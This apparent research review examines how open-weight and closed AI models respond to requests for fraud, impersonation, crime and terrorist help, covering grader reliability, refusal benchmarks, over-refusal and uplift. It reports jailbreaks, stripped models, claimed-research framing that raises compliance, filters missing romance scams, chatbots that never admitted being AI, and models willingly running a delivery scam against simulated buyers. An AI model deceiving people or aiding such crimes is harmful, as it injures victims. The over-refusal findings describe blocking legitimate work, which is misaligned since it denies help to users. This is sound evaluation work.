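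Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 60, answers 25 directly, and gives hedged compliance to the other 15, apologising first and then supplying what the user wanted. A grader that looks only at the opening words counts those 15 as refusals and reports a refusal rate of 75%, while one that reads each full answer reports 60%. If refusals score 0 and the 40 helpful answers have an average usefulness of 0.5, the mean harm score is (60 × 0 + 40 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.20.

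All three numbers describe the same 100 answers, and a developer could truthfully publish any of them. The harm score is the most informative, but a model that refused 80 requests and answered the other 20 perfectly would also score 0.20. A reader needs both the refusal rate and the average usefulness of the remaining answers to tell the two models apart.

Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT against human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase counting overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. One weakness of StrongREJECT is that a convincing answer can still be wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, changed the scoring instructions to ask how correct an answer was. That change makes sense for technical instructions, which have to work. The original scoring instructions are probably better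 for a message that impersonates a finance director, because it only has to convince the clerk.

### How far to trust an AI grader

Graders that judge content also make mistakes, especially on answers to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared common AI graders with human judgements of 6,642 answers from four open-weight models and found that, on average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. This result somewhat exaggerates the problem, because people labelled only answers that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, which removed nearly all the easy cases. But researchers rely on graders to judge these hard cases when they count successful jailbreaks.

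A high accuracy figure can be misleading if harmful answers are rare. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people marked 146 of 5,000 grading decisions as harmful, so a grader that labeled everything harmless would have been 97% accurate. The AI grader agreed with the human labels about 93% of the time, but it caught fewer than half of the harmful cases, and fewer than a quarter of the cases it flagged were harmful.

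Some subjects are also harder to grade than others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took requests from AIR-Bench, collected one model's answers, translated them into five languages and asked six AI graders whether each version was safe. A reliable grader should reach the same verdict in every language. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreement between languages was 0.80 for violence, crime and similar subjects, but 0.46 for regulated advice and automated decisions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most answers on these regulated subjects unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all, while the other graders were far more lenient.

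### Refusal rates of recent open-weight models

The most detailed recent figures for fraud and crime come from a developer, Reflection AI, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others. For each of 15 kinds of harm, outside contractors wrote 100 conversations, about half of which include attempts to get around the model's refusals. The fraud category includes scam scripts, forged documents and the impersonation of real people or institutions, and the illegal activities category includes theft, smuggling and evading the police.

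The first two columns of figures show how often a model refused a harmful request or steered towards a different, harmless goal. The last column shows how often it refused requests in a sample of 100,000 that people had sent to chatbots, nearly all of them harmless.

| Model | Fraud and deception | Illegal activities | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 92.4% | 91.6% | 2.3% |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 90.5% | 87.1% | 4.2% |
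| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 89.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 83.0% | 77.2% | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 81.1% | 71.2% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.7% | 65.2% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 75.8% | 67.3% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.6% | 49.6% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.1% | 43.5% | 2.0% |

Licence terms do not reliably predict how often a model refuses. Muse Glimmer and gpt-oss refuse more than most of the other models, despite their permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The results also include refusal rates for Muse Glimmer, which its model card omits. Newer versions tend to refuse more than older ones, and the refusal rate of DeepSeek's small Flash model on fraud rose by more than 26 percentage points between V4 and V4.1.

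Beam's top ranking deserves some scepticism because Reflection AI designed the test, ran it repeatedly during Beam's training to find weaknesses, and rewarded Beam in training under a very similar scoring rule. The other developers had no such advantage, so the comparison among their models is more informative than Beam's lead over them.

The scoring also counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the model leaves out the dangerous details, so the table probably overstates how often the models gave real help. Reflection AI checked its grader on 600 answers, and the grader matched the majority of three human raters on 91.5% of them.

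### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A typical test uses innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a process on a computer. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 40 safety and security tests. Four of them, with about 3,000 requests in all, measure over-refusal and count a refusal as a failure.

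Weidener and colleagues built their benchmark around this trade-off, writing 47 sets of three nearly identical protein-design tasks. In each set, the first task concerns a harmless human protein, the second one from a more dangerous organism, and the third one from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. Overall refusal rates across the 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The researchers also subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless tasks from its rate on the most dangerous ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often overall.

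Even this measure assumes that refusing is the right response, which is debatable. The tasks about dangerous pathogens describe legitimate research, but they are dual-use, meaning that the answers could also serve harmful purposes. A model that refuses them gets a better score but fails to help people developing treatments. Half of the 18 leading models often helped with these tasks while leaving things out or adding warnings, which a simple count of refusals cannot capture.

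Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had very different results in different tests. It refused about 95% of the protein-design tasks, more than any other model, but only 52% of harmful requests about biological weapons in Reflection AI's test. The standing instructions, the company hosting the model and the attempts at evasion in Reflection AI's conversations could all have contributed to the difference. Either figure alone would be very misleading about how cautious the model is.

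Over-refusal seems to be concentrated in sensitive subjects. Beam refused only 2.3% of ordinary requests, but it failed to help with 12.3% of clearly harmless requests that touched on one of the 15 kinds of harm, and with 29.2% of permissible requests in a grey area. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make this worse. One stage of Beam's safety training raised its refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the previous stage and cut its help with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage reversed most of both changes. Over-refusal is a further problem for open-weight models because repeated refusals give a nurse or novelist an honest reason to look for a stripped model, a copy without refusal training.

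### Willingness, capability and uplift

Refusal benchmarks measure willingness, which is whether a model will try to help. Capability is whether its help is any good. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. A model that is willing to help with misuse can still give useless help, or good help that adds little to what a search engine provides.

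Researchers measure capability with benchmarks made up of tasks that have checkable solutions. For example, Reflection AI gave models 50 hacking challenges in isolated computer systems, and the strongest two solved 31. Refusals can lower these scores. Several of the company's biology tests counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a cautious model may look less knowledgeable than it is. In a refusal test, a small model may score low on harm because it lacks the ability to help. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test based on crimes under US law, examined whether this was true of Google's small Gemma-2B. The model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the jailbreak, but gave detailed answers when its refusals failed. Its low harm score therefore came mainly from refusing, which a user can train away.

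Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, an open-weight model without refusal training that was already willing to answer. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. Someone using an open-weight model with its refusals removed can ask plainly and get its full ability, so a test that relies on jailbreaking the intact model may understate the help available. Some researchers therefore test both versions and report the difference in harmful help, called the safety gap.

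Neither kind of benchmark measures uplift. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This made the answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it means a model with a perfect harm score may save a criminal no more than an hour's work on each question. Reflection AI also warns that its biology scores do not show whether a model would improve anyone's laboratory work, and that success in hacking challenges is necessary but not sufficient evidence of uplift in real attacks.

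One way to estimate uplift is to compare the model's answer with what someone finds by searching in the same amount of time. This is fairly cheap, but it covers only information, and a user also has to understand the answer and act on it. A trial with people comes closer to measuring whether they can. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and a search engine and the rest only the search engine, set both groups the same task, and compare the results. Without the second group, a success is weak evidence that the model helped. In a 2023 exercise that Weidener and colleagues describe, chatbots suggested possible pandemic pathogens to students without expertise in under an hour, but this alone does not show how far the students would have got with a search engine.

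Trials are slow and expensive, and researchers cannot ethically let participants defraud strangers. A trial on fraud would have to use a substitute, such as sending simulated scams to people who have agreed to receive them. It should probably measure both the quality of the messages and how many participants write per hour, since competent fraudsters can already write a good email and a model may mainly make them faster.

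### Single questions in English

Most of these tests send one request at a time, nearly always in English. Real misuse can take many messages, and a user can respond to a refusal by asking for something slightly different. Reflection AI partly addresses this with 40 longer conversations in each category, but they average only three turns. Testing in other languages takes more than translating the requests, because the grader must also be reliable in each language. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that translation alone could change a grader's verdict.

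The most serious limit of these tests for fraud and impersonation is that the requests tend to reveal their purpose. Zeng and colleagues wrote theirs so that a human reader would clearly see the harmful intent, which is reasonable, because otherwise nobody could say whether the model should refuse. But a fraudster can ask for a short, urgent email from a finance director about a late payment without mentioning fraud. A 90% refusal rate for fraud is almost no evidence of how the model would respond to this request, and a model that learned to refuse it would also refuse real finance directors.

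## Impersonation without consent

Whether an urgent email in a finance director's name is impersonation depends on whether the director agreed to it and how the sender uses it. A language model cannot directly check either.

### Impersonation and its neighbours

Impersonating someone without consent means passing off words as those of a real person who has not agreed to it. Parody also uses a real person's name, but the joke depends on readers knowing that someone else wrote it. In role play, a user who asks a chatbot to talk like a famous physicist is the only reader and knows where the replies come from. A ghostwriter works for a person who will adopt the words as their own. An invented persona, such as a rich and lonely beautician on a dating app, can deceive a reader badly without using a real person's identity.

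Organisations are a borderline case. Meta's clause mentions only "another individual", but most people would also call a fake BBC page impersonation. It exploits trust in a real name, much as a fake email from a director does.

Impersonation and fraud overlap, but they are not the same. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the UK offence of fraud by false representation. The offender must dishonestly make a representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and must intend to make a gain, cause someone else a loss or expose them to a risk of loss. The beautician on the dating app may commit fraud without impersonating anybody. Impersonation can also occur without fraud. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites two criminal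 cases that predate language models, those of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators.

Four cases test the definition.

| Case | Would readers take the words as the named person's? | Has that person agreed? | Impersonation without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment request in a named manager's style | Yes | No | Yes |
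| Labelled satire of a politician | No, while the label stays on | No | No |
| Letter drafted for its signatory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot of a dead relative | The family would not; outsiders might | Often impossible to know | Depends on who is reading |

The payment request and the drafted letter may look identical. If the manager asked an assistant to write the request, it is just another drafted letter. The satire is harmless only while it is labeled. Someone else can copy the text without the label and pass it off as real, and the person who asked the model for it may never find out.

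The chatbot of a dead relative is the hardest case. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) mentions a chat program that grandchildren could ask for advice long after a person's death. Relatives who set up such a program know what it is, so it deceives nobody, although the dead person might have hated the idea. If the program answered the dead person's email and a bank took the replies as genuine, that would be impersonation.

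Consent can also involve more people than the one being imitated. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated their own lead author, who agreed to it. The system drew on an archive of his private messages, of which he had written only 38.9%. The archive covered 2,949 other people, and the team removed identifying details before using it. When commercial assistants began connecting to personal message archives, the strongest public objection to one release was that users' conversation partners had never agreed.

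### Why the ban is hard to train into a model

A developer can train its model to follow a ban on impersonation in several ways, but none works well. The model can refuse to write in any real person's name, but this would also block legitimate work by secretaries, speechwriters and satirists. It can ask whether the person has agreed, but fraudsters will lie. Or it can refuse only when the user reveals a harmful purpose, which stops only users careless enough to reveal one.

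Mai and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much the stated purpose of a request affects models' answers. With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote sequences of twelve requests covering three crimes, from planning to avoiding detection. The crimes were romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to make an employee transfer money or reveal information. Each sequence had an openly criminal version and one with an innocent explanation. The team tested 14 models and scored each answer from 1 to 6 for how usable it was. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, and material ready for immediate use 4.

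When users stated the criminal purpose, the average score was 1.62 for impersonating an executive, 1.46 for romance scams and 1.17 for identity theft. An innocent explanation raised the identity theft score to 1.89 and changed the other two scores less. The identity theft requests were more technical, and the models almost always refused them when the purpose was plain. The models were slightly more willing to help with social deception, whether or not the user admitted the purpose. Mai and colleagues suggest that the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear for social deception.

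All these averages are low. Across the three crimes, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, so most contained little that a criminal could use straight away. The two models that helped most readily were stripped open-weight models, which gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of answers, compared with 5.6% across all 14 models. The averages may understate the help available to someone who only needs one convincing email, because many of the requests concerned other stages of the crime.

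Few sources report refusal rates for impersonation alone. Reflection AI includes it in a broader fraud category, where the open-weight models it tested refused between about half and nine-tenths of requests. Zeng and colleagues separately tested the closer category of spear phishing, or sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular target. In their 2024 tests, models generally refused these requests less often than requests for help breaking into a network. Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, refused 50% of the spear-phishing requests and all of the network ones. Spear phishing can involve an invented sender instead of a real one, so the 50% figure only roughly indicates how often that model would have refused impersonation.

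A model can sometimes infer the user's purpose from a longer conversation. In one run of the executive impersonation test, a reasoning model refused a technical question because the earlier requests pointed to malicious intent. In another run, it answered the same question but noted that the information had both good and bad uses.

Software around the model could supply some of the missing facts. A company's email system records which employee has logged in, so it could let the finance director's assistant draft in the director's name and stop everyone else from doing so. Whoever runs a downloaded copy of the model decides whether to build such a check.

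### What a model contributes, and what it can't

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best description of how criminals divide this work. It draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors whom the operators had forced to take part. In the scam it describes, scammers send friendly messages, build trust over weeks or months, and then get the victim to put money into a fake investment.

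In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of staff worked on first contact and building trust, nearly all of it by text. This is the easiest part of the work to automate with a language model. From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said that workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish tone, draft replies from the chat history and write in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. Some operations were also testing a system in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once.

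A model can help a user impersonate a real person by copying that person's writing style from samples and working in personal details the user has found elsewhere. It can also keep a conversation going, translate it, and produce far more messages than a person could type.

The scam operations got everything else from other sources. They bought identity documents to open social media accounts, at $70 to $100 per profile, and used face-swapping software for the occasional video call. Fake investment websites cost as little as $200. Senior staff took over to extract the money, and specialists laundered it. Someone impersonating a finance director would similarly need a believable email address, a bank account to receive the payment, and a cloned voice if the clerk phones to check. Safeguards in a text model don't affect these other parts of the crime, but banks and email providers can act on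 them even when the model has no safeguards.

### How well models imitate a particular writer

Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six models could imitate the writing of ordinary people. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, gave each model three of a person's reviews, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product in the same style. Each model wrote 400 reviews. They then used a program that measures similarity of style to assess whether the new review and the originals could have the same author.

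Five of the six models almost always failed. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 2.5% and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. Two OpenAI models and DeepSeek 3.2, the only open-weight model in the test, never passed. On average, DeepSeek's reviews differed more from the target's style than two unrelated people's reviews typically differ from each other.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under each of two sets of instructions, its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between different reviews by the same human author. Copying might not be a drawback for a fraudster, though it would count against Gemini in a test of literary skill. A clerk is more likely to trust a fake email from the director if they recognise one of the director's favourite phrases in it.

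Other results depend heavily on the method. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that text from prompted models did not fool programs that verify authorship. Gupta and Ishihara likewise used instructions and writing samples instead of fine-tuning, because they reasoned that most offenders would choose an easy method. They found that detailed style guidance usually made little difference. But they also cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), who used open-weight models in a more deliberate attack on such programs and succeeded in up to 78% of attempts. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models copied personal style better in emails and news articles than in blogs and forum posts, which is a concern for companies because fraud against them often arrives by email.

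Few people check their messages with style-analysis software, so tests with human readers are closer to the real risk. Wellyanto and colleagues had people chat by text with two hidden partners, a friend and an impersonator of that friend. They began with humans in every role. The players all knew one another well but picked the real friend in only 17 of 30 rounds, about what guessing would produce. Players who chose wrong were still 72% confident on average.

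The team then built an AI impersonator of its lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed model, and ten years of his messages. Each reply cost about four cents. His friends and colleagues chose the AI over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI was more convincing than a friend imitating him, or less convincing than the author himself.

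The result of the human rounds may be the more useful one, because it suggests that text alone is weak evidence of identity even among friends. But the game was harder than real life, because players had to stick to a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask about shared memories. A suspicious clerk can ask the director a personal question or phone them.

Wellyanto and colleagues describe the Individual Turing Test, an experiment in which imitations built from a volunteer's private messages failed with acquaintances but did far better with people who had never met the volunteer. In *IMPersona*, a separate study in which models imitated participants in chats with people who knew them, fine-tuning a model on a person's messages worked better than giving it instructions and examples. Few fraudsters have ten years of a target's messages, but according to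 *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), *IMPersona* also raises the concern that impersonation is possible with limited data. Anyone with the necessary hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model in private, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model can inspect the messages a customer uploads.

### Trials of targeted phishing

Most spear phishing needs only a plausible sender, which is easier than imitating a friend. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports how many people clicked the link in four kinds of email. Emails that AI produced without help matched those by human experts, at 54% each, and the rate was only slightly higher, at 56%, when a person could correct the AI emails before sending. The control group's rate was 12%. The experts' emails offered a cross-disciplinary research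 project, which suggests that these emails relied more on an attractive proposal than on a forged identity.

*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a smaller pilot with 25 people, compared text messages by GPT-4, a closed model, with messages students wrote under time pressure. Each participant ranked 12 messages tailored to them and marked the cutoff in the ranking for those they would click on. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small. They couldn't tell which messages came from AI.

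Personal detail seems to make messages somewhat more convincing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages at four levels of personalisation. On average, people rated the messages 60% convincing, and the most personalised scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the least personalised. People said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails generated from people's public social media posts, which participants found less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. Participants were less suspicious when emails were more personal and when the sender seemed more credible. Impersonating someone the recipient trusts is an obvious way to seem credible, but neither study measured its effect.

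Most of these numbers measure clicks or intentions to click. A person who opens a link has not necessarily typed a password or sent any money, and people rating emails for a study know that nothing is at stake. The results also vary with the recipients and what counts as success. Mai and colleagues cite a trial by Heiding and Lermen (2026), who used six models to write phishing emails and deceived 11% of their older volunteers.

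### A week of conversation

Romance scams depend more on conversation than on any single message. They usually involve an invented persona, so most fall outside the definition of impersonation, but they are a good test of whether a model can keep up a false identity for days. Gressel and colleagues asked 22 people to chat with two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes a day over a week. The participants didn't know that one was an AI system, which the researchers had built from two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The human partners had six hours of training, and both the human and AI partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods.

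On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and about four (18%) for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One called the conversations "almost addictive".

The gap between the two partners is less certain than it appears from the percentages. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different reason, so some participants may have just preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff who did the chats as part of their normal work, without a professional scammer's experience or motivation. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model could pose as a person for a week without being found out. A few participants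 became suspicious, but the AI reassured nearly all of them.

Safeguards at the closed services did not prevent this. The researchers gave the instructions for their invented character to three closed models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked each model in five different ways whether it was AI. They asked each question 20 times per model, and none of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was AI.

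The team also tested three filters on 250 artificial romance-scam conversations, and they did no better. One was Llama Guard 3, which Meta publishes for developers to run alongside their models. It flagged 97.6% of fake tax-scam conversations and 75.6% of online shopping scams, but only 2% of the romance conversations, and every one of those flags was a false alarm over an innocent message. The early weeks of a romance scam consist of kind and attentive messages, so a filter that looks for threats or demands for money has nothing to detect.

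### Cases in which someone identified the model

CopyCop, a Russian influence network, is the clearest recorded case of impersonation using an open-weight model. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, a 2025 report by the security company Recorded Future, found evidence that the network runs its own "uncensored" models based on Meta's Llama 3. In a later article, *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, the company counted more than 300 websites since early 2025 that posed as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checking organisations. The models write and rewrite stories for these sites, mixing facts with falsehoods. The network also publishes deepfakes and fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers.

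Only part of this is impersonation in the strict sense. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Russian Network Pushes Fake Political News*, the network copied real news sites during an earlier phase in 2024, using a web address that resembled the BBC's, and also published under invented titles such as the *London Crier*. Only the copied sites exploited the names of real organisations, since a title like the *London Crier* is comparable to an invented persona.

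In its 2024 phase, the network was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. This phase should not count as open-weight misuse, because Recorded Future presented the use of Llama as new evidence in 2025, and that finding doesn't necessarily apply to the earlier articles.

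The network ran its own models, so account bans could not stop it. Russian military intelligence backs the network, according to a Euromaidan Press article on reporting by *The Register*, a technology news site, so a licence is unlikely to deter it either. It is less clear how much the models' lack of refusals mattered, because rewriting a news story with a political slant looks like ordinary editing, and an unmodified Llama 3 might well have done much of it.

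In most other cases the model is unknown, and Mai and colleagues note that incident reports rarely specify it. Romance fraud costs victims in the UK £106 million a year, and the average loss when someone impersonates a chief executive is more than £10,000, but these figures include fraud committed without any AI. Insiders from the Southeast Asian scam operations named ChatGPT, a closed service, as the tool used there. Managers, fearing government surveillance, had told workers to avoid Chinese models. That fear makes sense for a service hosted in China, but much less for a model running on the scammers' own computers. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. Cheaper open-weight models could change that, but none of the interviews showed that they had.

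The shortage of identified cases is weak evidence that open-weight impersonation is rare, because a private copy leaves the developer no records to search. The text offers some clues. Gupta and Ishihara trained a program to tell human reviews from those of their six models, and found that models tend to differ in the words and phrases they use most. An investigator with a single short email has far less text to analyse, and fine-tuning may have changed the model's word choices. Even a correct match would identify only the model, which thousands of people may have downloaded.

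## Help with illegal activity

Besides impersonation, developers' policies typically forbid using models for fraud, drug dealing, malicious software and violence. A model helps with illegal activity when it supplies something a person can use to commit a crime, such as a script for a scam, a program that steals passwords or advice on evading the police.

### A loose category

Criminal law covers far more than most tests of language models do. *LJ-Bench*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, lists 76 types of crime drawn from California's criminal law and the Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have adopted. They include homicide, money laundering, treason and crimes against animals. Earlier tests had covered 41 of them little or not at all. The models tested, which are now old, were easier to push into helping with crimes against society as a whole than with crimes against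 individuals.

Laws also differ between countries. The team matched its list to laws in Canada and China and to United Nations frameworks, but an offence with the same name can cover different conduct in different countries. Selling cannabis is a serious crime in some places and a licensed business in others. *The Safety Divide*, from the American anti-hate organisation ADL, asked open-weight models to argue that the Holocaust didn't happen, and found them easy to steer into antisemitic and dangerous content. Publishing such an argument is a crime in Germany and lawful in the United States. A developer that releases the same weights worldwide has to decide which country's law its refusal training should follow, or base the training on harm instead.

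The same text can also serve both honest users and offenders. A security tester and a thief may need the same program, and a novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a poison. *LJ-Bench* handles this by assuming that everyone who asks intends harm, which keeps the scoring simple. A developer that trained a model on the same assumption would drive away many honest users.

In practice, models decline most often when a request is clearly not innocent. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, models failed to comply with about 95% of requests involving violent crime and 92% involving sex-related crime, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice.

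### The counter-terrorism pilot

The broadest recent test of whether language models help with political violence is a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. Its executive director, Adam Hadley, described the pilot in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point.

The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were stripped models, which the team included as a worst case. Each test was one written question and one answer, with no jailbreak, follow-up or second attempt after a refusal. The team worded its questions in three ways: the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. It graded nearly 2,500 responses.

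The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they hedged but complied, so a grader that read only the opening words would probably have reported a refusal rate of 72%. The team judged that about a third of all responses offered more than a normal web search and would really help someone build a weapon or prepare a mass killing.

The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, which slightly lowers the overall refusal rate. If every model received about the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time.

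Refusals depended heavily on the subject. According to the press release announcing the results, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), models refused about 80% of questions on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons, firearms acquisition and improvised chemical weapons. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (keeping a plan and the people behind it hidden) and about planning with AI agents.

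Hadley suggests that developers built their refusals around the questions they expected to get. Some of these subjects, such as knives and private messaging, also have far more innocent uses than explosives do. Most people who ask about them aren't planning violence, and a model that refused them all would be tiresome to use. The explanation about innocent uses doesn't apply to improvised chemical weapons.

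Open weights did not determine how safe a model ranked. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. The two stripped models and two models from Mistral ranked last.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found similarly wide variation among chatbots that companies run as services. When it posed as people planning violent attacks, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Companies evidently don't always use the control that running a service gives them. Except for the stripped pair, the models in both tests still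 had their refusal training in place.

The pilot also compared the models' answers with web search. For each question, the team used software to run equivalent searches and gather what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, then graded the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine of them gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on. Few refusal tests attempt this comparison, but one such answer is enough to place a model among the fifteen, and the method measures only information.

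Hadley treats every figure as a lower bound, because real users can rephrase a question, persist or use a jailbreak. That is reasonable for any single question but less clearly true of the totals, which also depend on which 26 types of misuse and which 27 models the team picked. The sample is also small. Nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models is about 92 per model, or three to four for each type of misuse, so the wording of one question could noticeably change a model's result for that type. All the questions were in English.

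Hadley also argues that developers should test for terrorist misuse before each release and try to strip the safeguards from their own models before publishing the weights. His organisation offers to help with such testing. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls them among the most valuable developments in the field. His interest in the outcome is a good reason for another team to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

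### The effect of a stated purpose

In the pilot, models complied with 17% of requests when users stated a harmful purpose and 42% when users claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. Hadley considers this a structural weakness because safety training teaches models both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse attackers, and a claim to be doing research brings those aims into conflict.

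A model has little other evidence of a user's intent, however, and if it ignored the stated purpose it would have to treat researchers and attackers alike. A sensible developer would therefore want some gap between the two rates. The 17% rate for users who said they meant to cause harm is harder to defend. The stripped models account for a good part of it. Without them, and again assuming equal numbers of questions, the rate for the other 25 models would be around 11% for a harmful purpose and 38% for research.

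Mai and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests on fraud and identity theft. Every model gave more usable answers when the request came with an innocent explanation, by an average of 0.86 points on their six-point scale. The explanation also added 1.20 points on a second scale, which rated how far an answer went beyond a basic web search. The simple jailbreaks they tried had no measurable effect, and the user's apparent technical skill made very little difference.

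When requests came with an innocent explanation, a version of one of Meta's small Llama models stripped of its refusals had the highest predicted average for usability, at 3.26, between a draft that needs more work and material ready for use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.45. The stripped models still added disclaimers and ethical advice to their answers, so removing the refusals had not removed all the effects of safety training.

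Even so, 67.5% of all answers in these tests were refusals or contained no more than experts would expect from a basic search. Mai and colleagues relied on the experts' judgement and ran no searches for comparison, so the counter-terrorism pilot's method is stronger on this point.

### Ten models and a delivery scam

Mai and colleagues tested models as advisers to a human criminal. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether models would talk to the victim of a scam themselves. In this scam, which is common on marketplace sites, someone offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance, and never delivers.

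Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, told ten models to play the seller, without using a jailbreak. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, as one of four characters ranging from trusting to wary. Each model took part in 120 conversations, with no real buyers or money.

The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). In the rest, the buyer walked away or the two sides reached no agreement. The table gives the number of conversations with each outcome.

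| Model | Weights | Buyer paid in advance | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 104 | 1 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | Open | 102 | 0 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Open | 99 | 13 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (Nvidia) | Open | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | Closed | 90 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | Open | 89 | 0 | 12 |
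| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 78 | 0 | 41 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Open | 58 | 55 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 25 | 7 | 88 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Closed | 0 | 120 | 0 |

The six open-weight models obtained a payment in 76% of their conversations, compared with 40% for the four closed models. Most of this gap comes from Grok and Claude Opus. OpenAI's model obtained payments about as often as Alibaba's.

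Here Kimi K3 refused or warned the buyer in 13 of 120 conversations (about 11%), and GLM-5.3 never did. Both models refused far more often in Reflection AI's test, where Kimi K3 declined about 81% of harmful requests involving fraud and GLM-5.3 about 76%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Squire's instructions did not contain the word "scam".

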